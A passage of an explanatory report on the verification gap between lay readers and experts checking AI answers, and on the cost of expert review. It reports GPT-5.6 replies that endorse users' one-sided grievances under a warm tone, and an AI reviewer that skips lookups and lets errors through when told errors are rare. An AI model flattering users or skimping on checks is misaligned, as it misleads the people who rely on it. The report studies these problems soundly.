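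The list can't show which view is right. Its 2,334 cases imply about 4,700 filings with invented material if courts expose half of them, and about 233,000 if courts expose one in a hundred. To calculate an error rate from either number, researchers would also need to know how many filings people prepared with AI. The three cases above have the same limitation, because each became public only after someone complained.

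Checking every document can find errors without waiting for complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. Invented references were especially common in fields that had adopted AI quickly, and among small teams and early-career researchers. These authors were mostly writing about their own fields, so many of them could have recognised a suspicious title. But an audit like this finds only references that don't exist. Somebody still has to read the real studies a paper cites to find out whether they support its claims.

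## How much better experts are at catching errors

Usually only an expert can read a cited study and judge whether it supports a claim. How many more errors an expert would catch than a lay reader (the verification gap) is less clear, because few studies have had both judge the same answers with known errors. The best-known figures come from a test of something slightly different.

### A science test for experts and non-experts

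In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks AI benchmarks, people with PhDs in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, even with more than 30 minutes of unrestricted web access, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

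The 31-point gap understates how much more the experts knew, because some right answers are lucky guesses. If people either know an answer or pick at random, the share they know is (score − 25%) / 75%, which is 53% for the experts and 12% for the non-experts.

GPQA measures how well people answer questions, not how well they check someone else's answers. Suppose people check a chatbot by solving each problem themselves and rejecting any answer that differs from theirs. If their mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, a non-expert would make the same mistake as the chatbot 22% of the time and an expert 12%, so they would catch 78% and 88% of its wrong answers, a gap of only 10 points. They would differ more on right answers, of which the non-expert would reject 66% and the expert 35%.

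Few lay readers check answers this way. Someone who reads a fluent explanation first may never try to solve the problem, and would probably catch far fewer than 78% of the errors. An expert may recognise a good explanation of an answer they couldn't have found alone. So the verification gap on these questions could be much smaller or much larger than 31 points.

According to LabIndex, a catalogue of AI benchmarks, Rein and colleagues built GPQA for experiments on "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. These experiments need questions that the supervisors can't answer or look up, but whose answers the researchers know. Researchers can then give non-experts help from an AI and see whether it leads them to the right answer or convinces them of a wrong one.

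AI models now outscore the experts too. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions. LabIndex puts the experts' score on that subset at 81.3%, higher than their score on the full set, perhaps because the selection also favoured well-made questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) no longer tests new models because the top scores have levelled off near the maximum. Some of the remaining errors may be due to flaws in the test, since LabIndex cites an estimate that about 8% of the questions are invalid.

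If GPT-6 Astra's mistakes were unrelated to the experts' mistakes, the model would be the correct one in about six of every seven cases where exactly one of them was right. An expert who rejected every answer that differed from their own would therefore mostly reject correct ones. To catch the model's few errors, the expert would have to find the flaw in its reasoning.

### Lay readers and trained judges on the same replies

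Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, compared lay and expert judgments directly. They had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. For each post, the model wrote one reply without special instructions, one as a close friend and one as a therapist. The researchers grouped what the replies did into three kinds of behaviour:

- **Soothing:** comforting the user, for example by calling their feelings understandable.
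- **Reframing:** offering another way to see the situation.
- **Endorsing:** agreeing with the user about what caused the problem or who was to blame.

Only endorsing resembles an error, and even that is sometimes appropriate because some people really have been treated unfairly. But a reply that treats one side of a quarrel as fact could entrench the user's view, and a warm tone can make this hard to notice.

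In the lay experiment, 94 US adults each read one post and its three replies. Each reply received about three ratings, and the majority decided whether a behaviour was present. Two clinically trained judges from a university counselling programme rated 60 of the same replies. The cases where both judges agreed served as the standard.

*Sensitivity* is the share of present behaviours that the lay majority noticed, and *specificity* is the share of absent behaviours that it marked as absent. For a reader checking answers, sensitivity corresponds to the share of wrong answers caught, and specificity to the share of right answers accepted.

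| Behaviour | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% |

Lay readers missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsing, but with so few instances, their true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. They distinguished endorsing from its absence about as well as they did the other two behaviours, since sensitivity and specificity add up to almost the same total for all three (145 to 147 points). They missed more instances of endorsing because they were more reluctant to report it, which also led them to raise fewer false alarms. Chi and colleagues instead conclude that lay evaluation has a blind spot for endorsing.

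The low agreement among individual lay readers is better evidence for the blind spot. Their agreement about endorsing was 0.08, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.29 for soothing.

The judges' shared verdict was the standard, so their sensitivity is 100% by definition and the verification gap for endorsing is at most 40 points. If an expert caught 80% of the instances, the gap would be 20 points. The two judges often disagreed about endorsing, with an agreement score of only 0.40 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The average lay rating matched the average expert rating about as well (0.41), although averaging raises agreement by smoothing out individual quirks.

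Unlike ordinary users, the lay readers also had a list of behaviours to look for and were reading replies to strangers. People have less reason to question a reply that supports their own grievance. Even with these advantages, the lay readers rated the three kinds of reply as about equally helpful (2.73 to 2.87 out of 4). Across the full set of nearly 9,000 replies, the "friend" endorsed users' views more than the "therapist" did.

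### Specialists who were sure and specialists who weren't

*Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)* (Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, 2023) studied differences among specialists. An ontology here is a structured vocabulary in which each term has a definition and links to related terms. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a smaller model wrote definitions for terms in ontologies covering subjects such as cells, diseases and food. People who edit and maintain ontologies scored these and human-written definitions from 1 to 5, without knowing which were which. The human definitions averaged 4.07 overall, while those by GPT-3.5, the best-scoring model, averaged 3.63.

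Evaluators could also rate their confidence in their scores from 1 to 5. They scored human and AI definitions about the same when they were least confident, and their scores increasingly favored the human definitions as their confidence rose (correlation 0.973).

The correlation of 0.973 rests on at most five points, one for each level of confidence. With so few points, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.64 to almost 1, by a standard approximation. A correlation also measures how closely points follow a straight line, not how steep the line is, so it doesn't show how much better the confident evaluators were.

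Toro and colleagues argue that people who know less about a subject are more likely to accept a plausible but flawed definition. That may be right, but unsure evaluators might also give everything a middling score, which would also shrink the difference between the scores for human and AI definitions. The study didn't include lay readers, since even the least confident evaluators worked with ontologies. Steyvers and colleagues found that self-rated knowledge can be a poor guide among ordinary readers.

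*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what close knowledge of a subject adds. An AI system described how researchers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. A developer who specialised in language models noted that the answer lacked detail and left out crucial information. A scientist judging the same answer recognised that it omitted the first test, which had produced most of the lessons for improving the array, and that it contained an error about the order of the tests.

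But experts can miss errors even in answers about their own papers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues watched ten scientists judge such answers, then gave them a list of 20 types of error. The list seemed to help them notice subtle fabrications and citation errors they had overlooked.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Experts may also know the right answer but abandon it when an AI disagrees. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

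| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the cases in the second group had sound advice. If physicians did as well on those cases as the group with error-free advice, they got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. The advice was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read it may therefore have been larger.

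The trial can't show how much of the drop came from physicians being misled, because the comparison group had correct advice and no group worked without AI. Some physicians who got flawed advice may have failed only because they lacked the help that the others received. All the physicians also had AI training, which may have reduced the harm from the flawed advice without preventing it.

A study of dermatology questions avoids part of this problem by recording what doctors thought before they saw the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians made 736 decisions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its citations. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%) and gave it up in 17.

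The earlier finding that citations weakened this resistance rests on only these 48 cases. The physicians themselves judged whether the citations supported the AI's answer, so some may have been persuaded first and then read the citations generously. They had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which probably made them harder to sway than doctors who read the AI's answer first.

Overall, the advice still raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed only 23 right answers to wrong ones. But when the AI was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer in only 64% of cases. Experts therefore accept some bad advice and reject some good advice.

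A review in *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that other trials also found both kinds of mistake. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

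Doctors can also miss simple fabrications. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 AI-written drafts and found one that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed this from their notes, but the least experienced left it in. One error is not enough evidence to show that experience made the difference.

### How often experts disagree

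When experts disagree about which answers are wrong, the size of the verification gap depends on whose verdict researchers use. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three doctors judged the same 70 ChatGPT 3.5 answers to questions about drug treatment.

| Doctor's experience | Answers in which they reported wrong information |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 45.7% |
| 4 years | 32.9% |
| 23 years | 55.7% |

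The doctors' agreement score was 0.486, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the researchers considered anything below 0.667 insufficient. The most experienced doctor, a specialist in clinical pharmacology, reported errors in 39 of the answers, while the doctor with four years' experience reported errors in only 23. If the specialist was right every time, the less experienced doctor caught at most 59% of the answers that contained errors. But the specialist may have been too strict, and with only one doctor at each level of experience, personal standards could explain the differences as well as experience could.

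Disagreement was less common in SciArena, where a second researcher chose the same answer as the first 82% of the time. Choosing the better of two answers may be easier than deciding whether one contains an error.

Experts can also differ without anyone being wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts who reviewed the same research papers on microbes and cancer generally named different but complementary limitations. This suggests that one expert may find only some of the problems in a complicated text, though these experts were not reviewing AI answers.

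### Comparing the estimates

The table sets these results beside those of two earlier experiments, by Wu and Aji and by Shekar and colleagues.

| Study | Field | Task | Lay result | Expert result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rein and colleagues (GPQA) | Science | Answer hard questions | 34% right | 65% right | 31 points, for answering |
| Chi and colleagues | Emotional support | Notice endorsing | 60% noticed | 100% by definition | At most 40 points |
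| Shekar and colleagues | Medicine | Reject low-accuracy answers | 13% rejected | Physicians set the standard | At most 87 points |
| Wu and Aji | General questions | Penalise several major errors | 66 Elo points | 270 Elo points | 204 Elo points |
| Toro and colleagues | Biomedical and related terms | Score human definitions above AI ones | No lay readers; unsure specialists saw no difference | Confident specialists saw a difference | Not a percentage |

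Experts did better than lay readers in every study that compared them, but averaging the gaps would be meaningless because only two of the five measure the share of flaws caught. Both of those are upper limits, since the experts set the standard for what counted as a flaw. The 87-point gap is especially doubtful because some of the low-accuracy answers may not have been wrong. Wu and Aji's experts were not specialists, so their result may reflect careful reading more than expertise.

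The difference patients see between chatbot and physician replies also depends on the question. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages* had a panel of patients rate replies to messages from people with cancer. For educational questions, about 22% of the panel's ratings were "slightly trustworthy" or worse for both the chatbot and the physicians. For medical decisions, the chatbot's share rose to 49%, while the physicians' fell to 7%. These ratings don't show whether experts would have seen the same differences, so they don't measure the gap between experts and patients either.

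Any figure would also apply only to one model's errors. A doctor with one year's experience reported mistakes about drugs in nearly half of GPT-3.5's answers. A better model makes fewer mistakes, and the obvious ones may disappear first. If experts then miss a larger share of the remaining ones, the verification gap could shrink without lay readers getting any better at catching errors.

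## What expert review costs

A reader who can't check an AI's work can pay someone who can, and the price depends mainly on how long the check takes. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured both the time and the price for a test that OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting. On 220 of the test's tasks, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. At the median US wage for each occupation, the work cost $361 and the review $86.

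Software timed the reviews, but the 404-minute figure comes from professionals' own estimates, which others in the same occupation checked. The reviewers compared unlabeled versions, one by the AI and one by a professional. Someone who has only the AI's version has less to read but nothing to compare it with. Finding every error in a document may also take longer than deciding which of two documents is better.

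### Try once, then fix

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how much time a professional saves by letting an AI try first. The professional reviews the AI's version and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole job from scratch:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the model's time, *R* is the review time and *H* is the time a professional needs without AI. The win rate, *w*, is how often expert graders favoured the AI's version over a professional's, and it stands in for the chance that the version is good enough. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is

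4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This 1.12-fold speed-up saves 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours. The AI saves time only if *w* × *H* exceeds *M* + *R*, so a model as fast as GPT-5 needs a win rate above 28%. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, and a professional using it this way would have taken longer than one working alone.

If the professional keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, the expected time is (*M* + *R*) / *w*. For GPT-5 that is 291 minutes, a 1.39-fold speed-up. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a model may fail the same task repeatedly.

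The formula probably overstates the time that losing versions add. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing versions, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic". If professionals redid only that share of the losing versions, the expected time would be about 185 minutes, a 2.2-fold speed-up.

### Review time limits the savings

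Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that if fixing a failed version took no time, a professional using GPT-5 would need only 4.5 minutes of model time and 109 minutes of review, a 3.56-fold speed-up. Even a model that worked instantly and never failed would raise the speed-up only to 404/109, or about 3.7. OpenAI had announced that leading models could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster" than experts, but that figure leaves out the review.

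The limit depends on the average length of the tasks. A summary table in *GDPval* gives an average of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would raise the limit to about 5.2. There is a limit with either average, because a faster model does not shorten the review.

These calculations also assume that the review is perfect. Lijo suggests a more realistic model in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is

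1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. If κ were an hour, a 109-minute review would find 84% of errors, and doubling its length would find 97%. Each extra minute finds less than the one before, so at some point it costs more than the errors it is likely to prevent.

Lijo uses this to work out what happens when reviewers choose the length of each check by weighing their time against the harm from a missed error. As the AI improves, they check less. This saves time, but the share of documents with a missed error stays the same until the AI is good enough for them to skip the check altogether. The result depends on the formula and on reviewers knowing how often the AI is wrong, which people who judge it by its polish may not know.

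### The same sum with newer models

Newer models have scored higher than GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that graders rated GPT-5.2's version at least as good as the professional's in 70.9% of comparisons, and its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5's 39% evidently includes ties too, so the figures are comparable.

Newer models may take longer over each task. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as more than 11 times as fast as a professional, which implies up to 37 minutes per task. For GPT-5.5, the table uses both that time and GPT-5's.

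| Model | Win or tie rate | Model time (minutes) | Expected total (minutes) | Speed-up | Review's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4.5 | 360 | 1.12 | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 37 | 264 | 1.5 | 41% |
| GPT-5.5, if slow | 84.9% | 37 | 207 | 2.0 | 53% |
| GPT-5.5, if fast | 84.9% | 4.5 | 175 | 2.3 | 62% |

Redoing failed work took most of the time with GPT-5, whereas review takes more than half of it with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's results for later models don't include a win rate against professionals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) compares models with one another instead, and the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* omit the test. These models would probably win more often, but the limit of 3.7 would still apply.

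*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) provides a measured result to compare with the formula, using records of experts doing the same 220 tasks with and without AI. Those with AI spent about 23% less time (a 1.3-fold speed-up), even counting the time they spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. They may have used weaker models than GPT-5.5, or spent some of the saved time improving the work. An AI judge found that the open model GLM 5.2 matched or beat the assisted experts' work only about half as often as it matched or beat the unassisted experts' work.

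### What reviewers charge

The $86 for a review in *GDPval* is based on median wages, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experts as experienced as theirs would probably cost more. Rates at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI models, are a better guide to the market. Angelo (2026) reported in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* that Mercor's website gave an average rate of $86 an hour in January 2026. This is the same number as in *GDPval*, but for one hour instead of a whole review. At this rate, a 109-minute review costs $156.

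Mercor has since raised the average on its website to $91. Rates vary widely by profession. Mercor's *Medical Expert* listing offers US doctors $130 to $180 an hour, and its *Domain Expert* listing offers radiologists $100 to $130. Staton's *A profile of Mercor*, in the Financial Times, says radiologists can earn up to $375. The only figure for lawyers is an older estimate in Sacra's *LinkedIn for data labelers*, which gives $50 to $100 for doctors, lawyers and people with PhDs.

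The research firm Sacra puts contractors' pay at 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue, so clients pay roughly 1.4 to 1.7 times what the reviewer receives. The last column of the table assumes that this ratio applies to every profession.

| Reviewer | Hourly rate | Reviewer's pay for 109 minutes | Cost to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer (older estimate) | $50–100 | $91–182 | $130–303 |
| Average, January 2026 | $86 | $156 | $223–260 |
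| Average, late 2026 | $91 | $165 | $236–276 |
| Radiologist (listing) | $100–130 | $182–236 | $260–394 |
| Doctor (listing) | $130–180 | $236–327 | $337–545 |
| Radiologist (highest rate) | $375 | $681 | $973–1,135 |

A tenant with a question about a lease can't easily get expert review at these prices, because Mercor mainly serves AI developers. The tenant would have to go to a law firm, whose fee also covers its premises, staff and insurance. If the firm charged $350 an hour (an invented figure), 109 minutes would cost $636. In return, the tenant would get a lawyer who can ask about the facts and can usually be held responsible for careless advice.

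Most chatbot answers are also much shorter than the documents in *GDPval*, many of which took professionals hours to produce. A doctor might read a 200-word answer in two minutes. But the answer may be wrong for a reason that doesn't appear in it. One person with a severe headache didn't mention that it had started suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have to question the patient to discover the omission. That would turn the review into an ordinary consultation, so where seeing a doctor is free, the patient may as well see one first.

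### Paying experts to test a model

Experts can also grade a sample of a model's answers, which spreads the cost over everyone who uses the model. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine expert comparisons for each of the 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. At $86 an hour, that is at least $170,000 per model, or about $1.2 million for the seven models they tested. For a model with 10 million users, $170,000 is less than two cents per user.

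Patwardhan and colleagues say the test is expensive to run. They also trained an AI grader, which agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Having experts write scoring guides that a program can reuse also saves money. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* compares writing these guides to designing the bar exam for lawyers. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, uses guides written by doctors.

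A test of this kind estimates how often a model is wrong, but a reader with a single answer about a lease still doesn't know whether that answer is wrong.

### When a review is worth its fee

A reader should pay for a review when

*p* × *g* × *L* > fee

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *g* is the share of errors that the expert would catch and the reader would miss. If the expert catches every error the reader would, *g* equals the verification gap.

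In a hypothetical example, an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, *g* is 50% and the review costs $156. The review prevents a loss 5% of the time (10% × 50%), so it breaks even when that loss is $3,120 ($156 / 0.05). With Mercor's mark-up, the break-even loss would be about $4,500 to $5,200.

The table shows the break-even loss for a $156 review under other assumptions.

| Chance that the answer is wrong | *g* = 20% | *g* = 50% | *g* = 80% |
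|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $2,600 | $1,040 | $650 |
| 10% | $7,800 | $3,120 | $1,950 |
| 2% | $39,000 | $15,600 | $9,750 |

Expert review is seldom worth the fee for a choice between two phone contracts, but it could be for a dispute over who owns a house, even if the answer is very likely to be right. As models improve, *p* falls and fewer answers are worth reviewing. If *g* falls too, the break-even loss rises further.

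The reader has to guess both the error rate and the gap between experts and lay readers. Published error rates come from other people's questions, and studies comparing the two groups give only rough limits for the gap, so it is safer to try a range of values. The review is worth buying if the loss is well above the break-even figure even with a low error rate and a small gap.

The rule also leaves out some costs. An expert who finds an error may charge to fix it, which raises the break-even loss by the price of the repair. Redoing a 404-minute job at $86 an hour costs $579, so the break-even loss would rise from $3,120 to about $3,700. Experts also sometimes reject right answers. If a reviewer rejected 5% of them and each mistake cost $200, reviews would cost about $9 more on average.

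Some decisions can't wait for expert review. Someone with a sudden, severe headache should go to hospital without first paying a doctor to check the chatbot's answer.

Lijo does a similar calculation in minutes for an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some advice on using it took 26.2 minutes on average and were right 60% of the time. Those without GPT-4 took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Using GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes per task but added about 25 wrong answers per 100 tasks, so it saved time overall only if someone could later catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept this trade-off.

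### Sampling and second opinions

An organisation that uses AI regularly can have experts check a random sample of the work. If it produces 1,000 documents a month, reviewing all of them at $156 each costs $156,000, while reviewing 100 costs $15,600. The sample catches only about a tenth of the errors that a full review would, but it shows whether a full review is worthwhile. If reviewers find errors in 10 of the 100, a full review would probably find errors in about 5% to 18% of all the documents.

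Sampling can also show when it is safe to stop reviewing. Suppose each missed error costs $10,000 and reviewers catch 50 percentage points more of the errors than the staff would. A $156 review then pays for itself only if more than 3.1% of documents are wrong. Lijo's rule of thumb is that showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below *q* takes about 3/*q* reviews in a row without an error. Showing that the rate is below 3.1% therefore takes 95 reviews, which cost about $14,800. If the reviewers catch only 70% of errors, the organisation needs 136 reviews in a row without finding one. It should start counting again when it changes the model or the kind of work.

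A second expert usually adds less than the first. If the first catches 70% of errors and the second catches 70% of the rest, the second adds 21 percentage points. With a 10% chance of error and another $156 fee, the second review is worth its fee only if an error would cost more than about $7,400. This calculation assumes that what one expert misses is independent of what the other misses, but experts with the same training, like chatbots trained on the same texts, may overlook the same errors.

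AI reviewers are cheaper, but Lijo found that they could miss errors when told that the author rarely made them. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written summaries of company accounts, each with nine figures. It could look up every figure, but its instructions set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error. Lijo varied the error rate he told the reviewer, but 30% of the summaries always contained a wrong figure. When he told it the true rate, it let no errors through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 summaries, and 22.5% of the summaries still contained an error after the review. All the missed errors were in figures it hadn't looked up. The experiment tested one model with explicit penalties, but some of the lawyers who filed invented cases had also trusted a colleague instead of checking.

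### How scarce the experts are

Mercor reports paying experts $4 million a day. At $91 an hour, that buys about 44,000 hours, enough for roughly 24,000 reviews of 109 minutes each. Mercor is one company in a larger market, but experts could still review only a tiny share of the answers chatbots give.

There is little sign of a general shortage of expert reviewers so far. Mercor's daily payments roughly doubled during 2026, while its average rate rose by only about 6%. But the mix of jobs may have changed, and some specialties can be short of reviewers even when the average rate rises little. Radiologists who know a particular imaging program, for example, are harder to find than people who can judge a marketing plan. Doctors who review AI answers may also have less time for patients.

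Most of this expertise goes to AI developers. These developers provided about 91% of Mercor's $614 million gross revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Weinberg and Hornstein in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. This may be a good use of scarce experts, because an error they correct in training can stay corrected for every later user, while a review of one answer helps one reader. But developers rather than readers choose which subjects the experts work on.

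### Who pays and who loses

Under the rule, people should pay for a review when it saves them money, but the person who decides whether to check an answer often doesn't bear the loss if it is wrong. A developer may count only the customers it would lose and the lawsuits it would face over a wrong answer, and ignore most of the harm to the reader.

The Oregon winery case shows how far these losses can differ. If looking up each of the 15 nonexistent cases took ten minutes and the lawyer's time was worth $350 an hour, checking them all would have cost $875. The median penalty for US lawyers in Charlotin's database is $3,000, so a lawyer thinking only of the penalty would check only if the chance of receiving one was above 29%. With the $110,204 that the Oregon lawyers had to pay, a chance of 0.8% would have been enough. A larger penalty makes checking worthwhile even when the chance of receiving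 it is small, and Judge Clarke added legal fees to the fixed fines for much the same reason.

Neither sum includes the loss to the client, who could no longer pursue her $12 million claim. Even a client with no part in the briefs would have depended on a lawyer whose own expected loss was far smaller than the client's.
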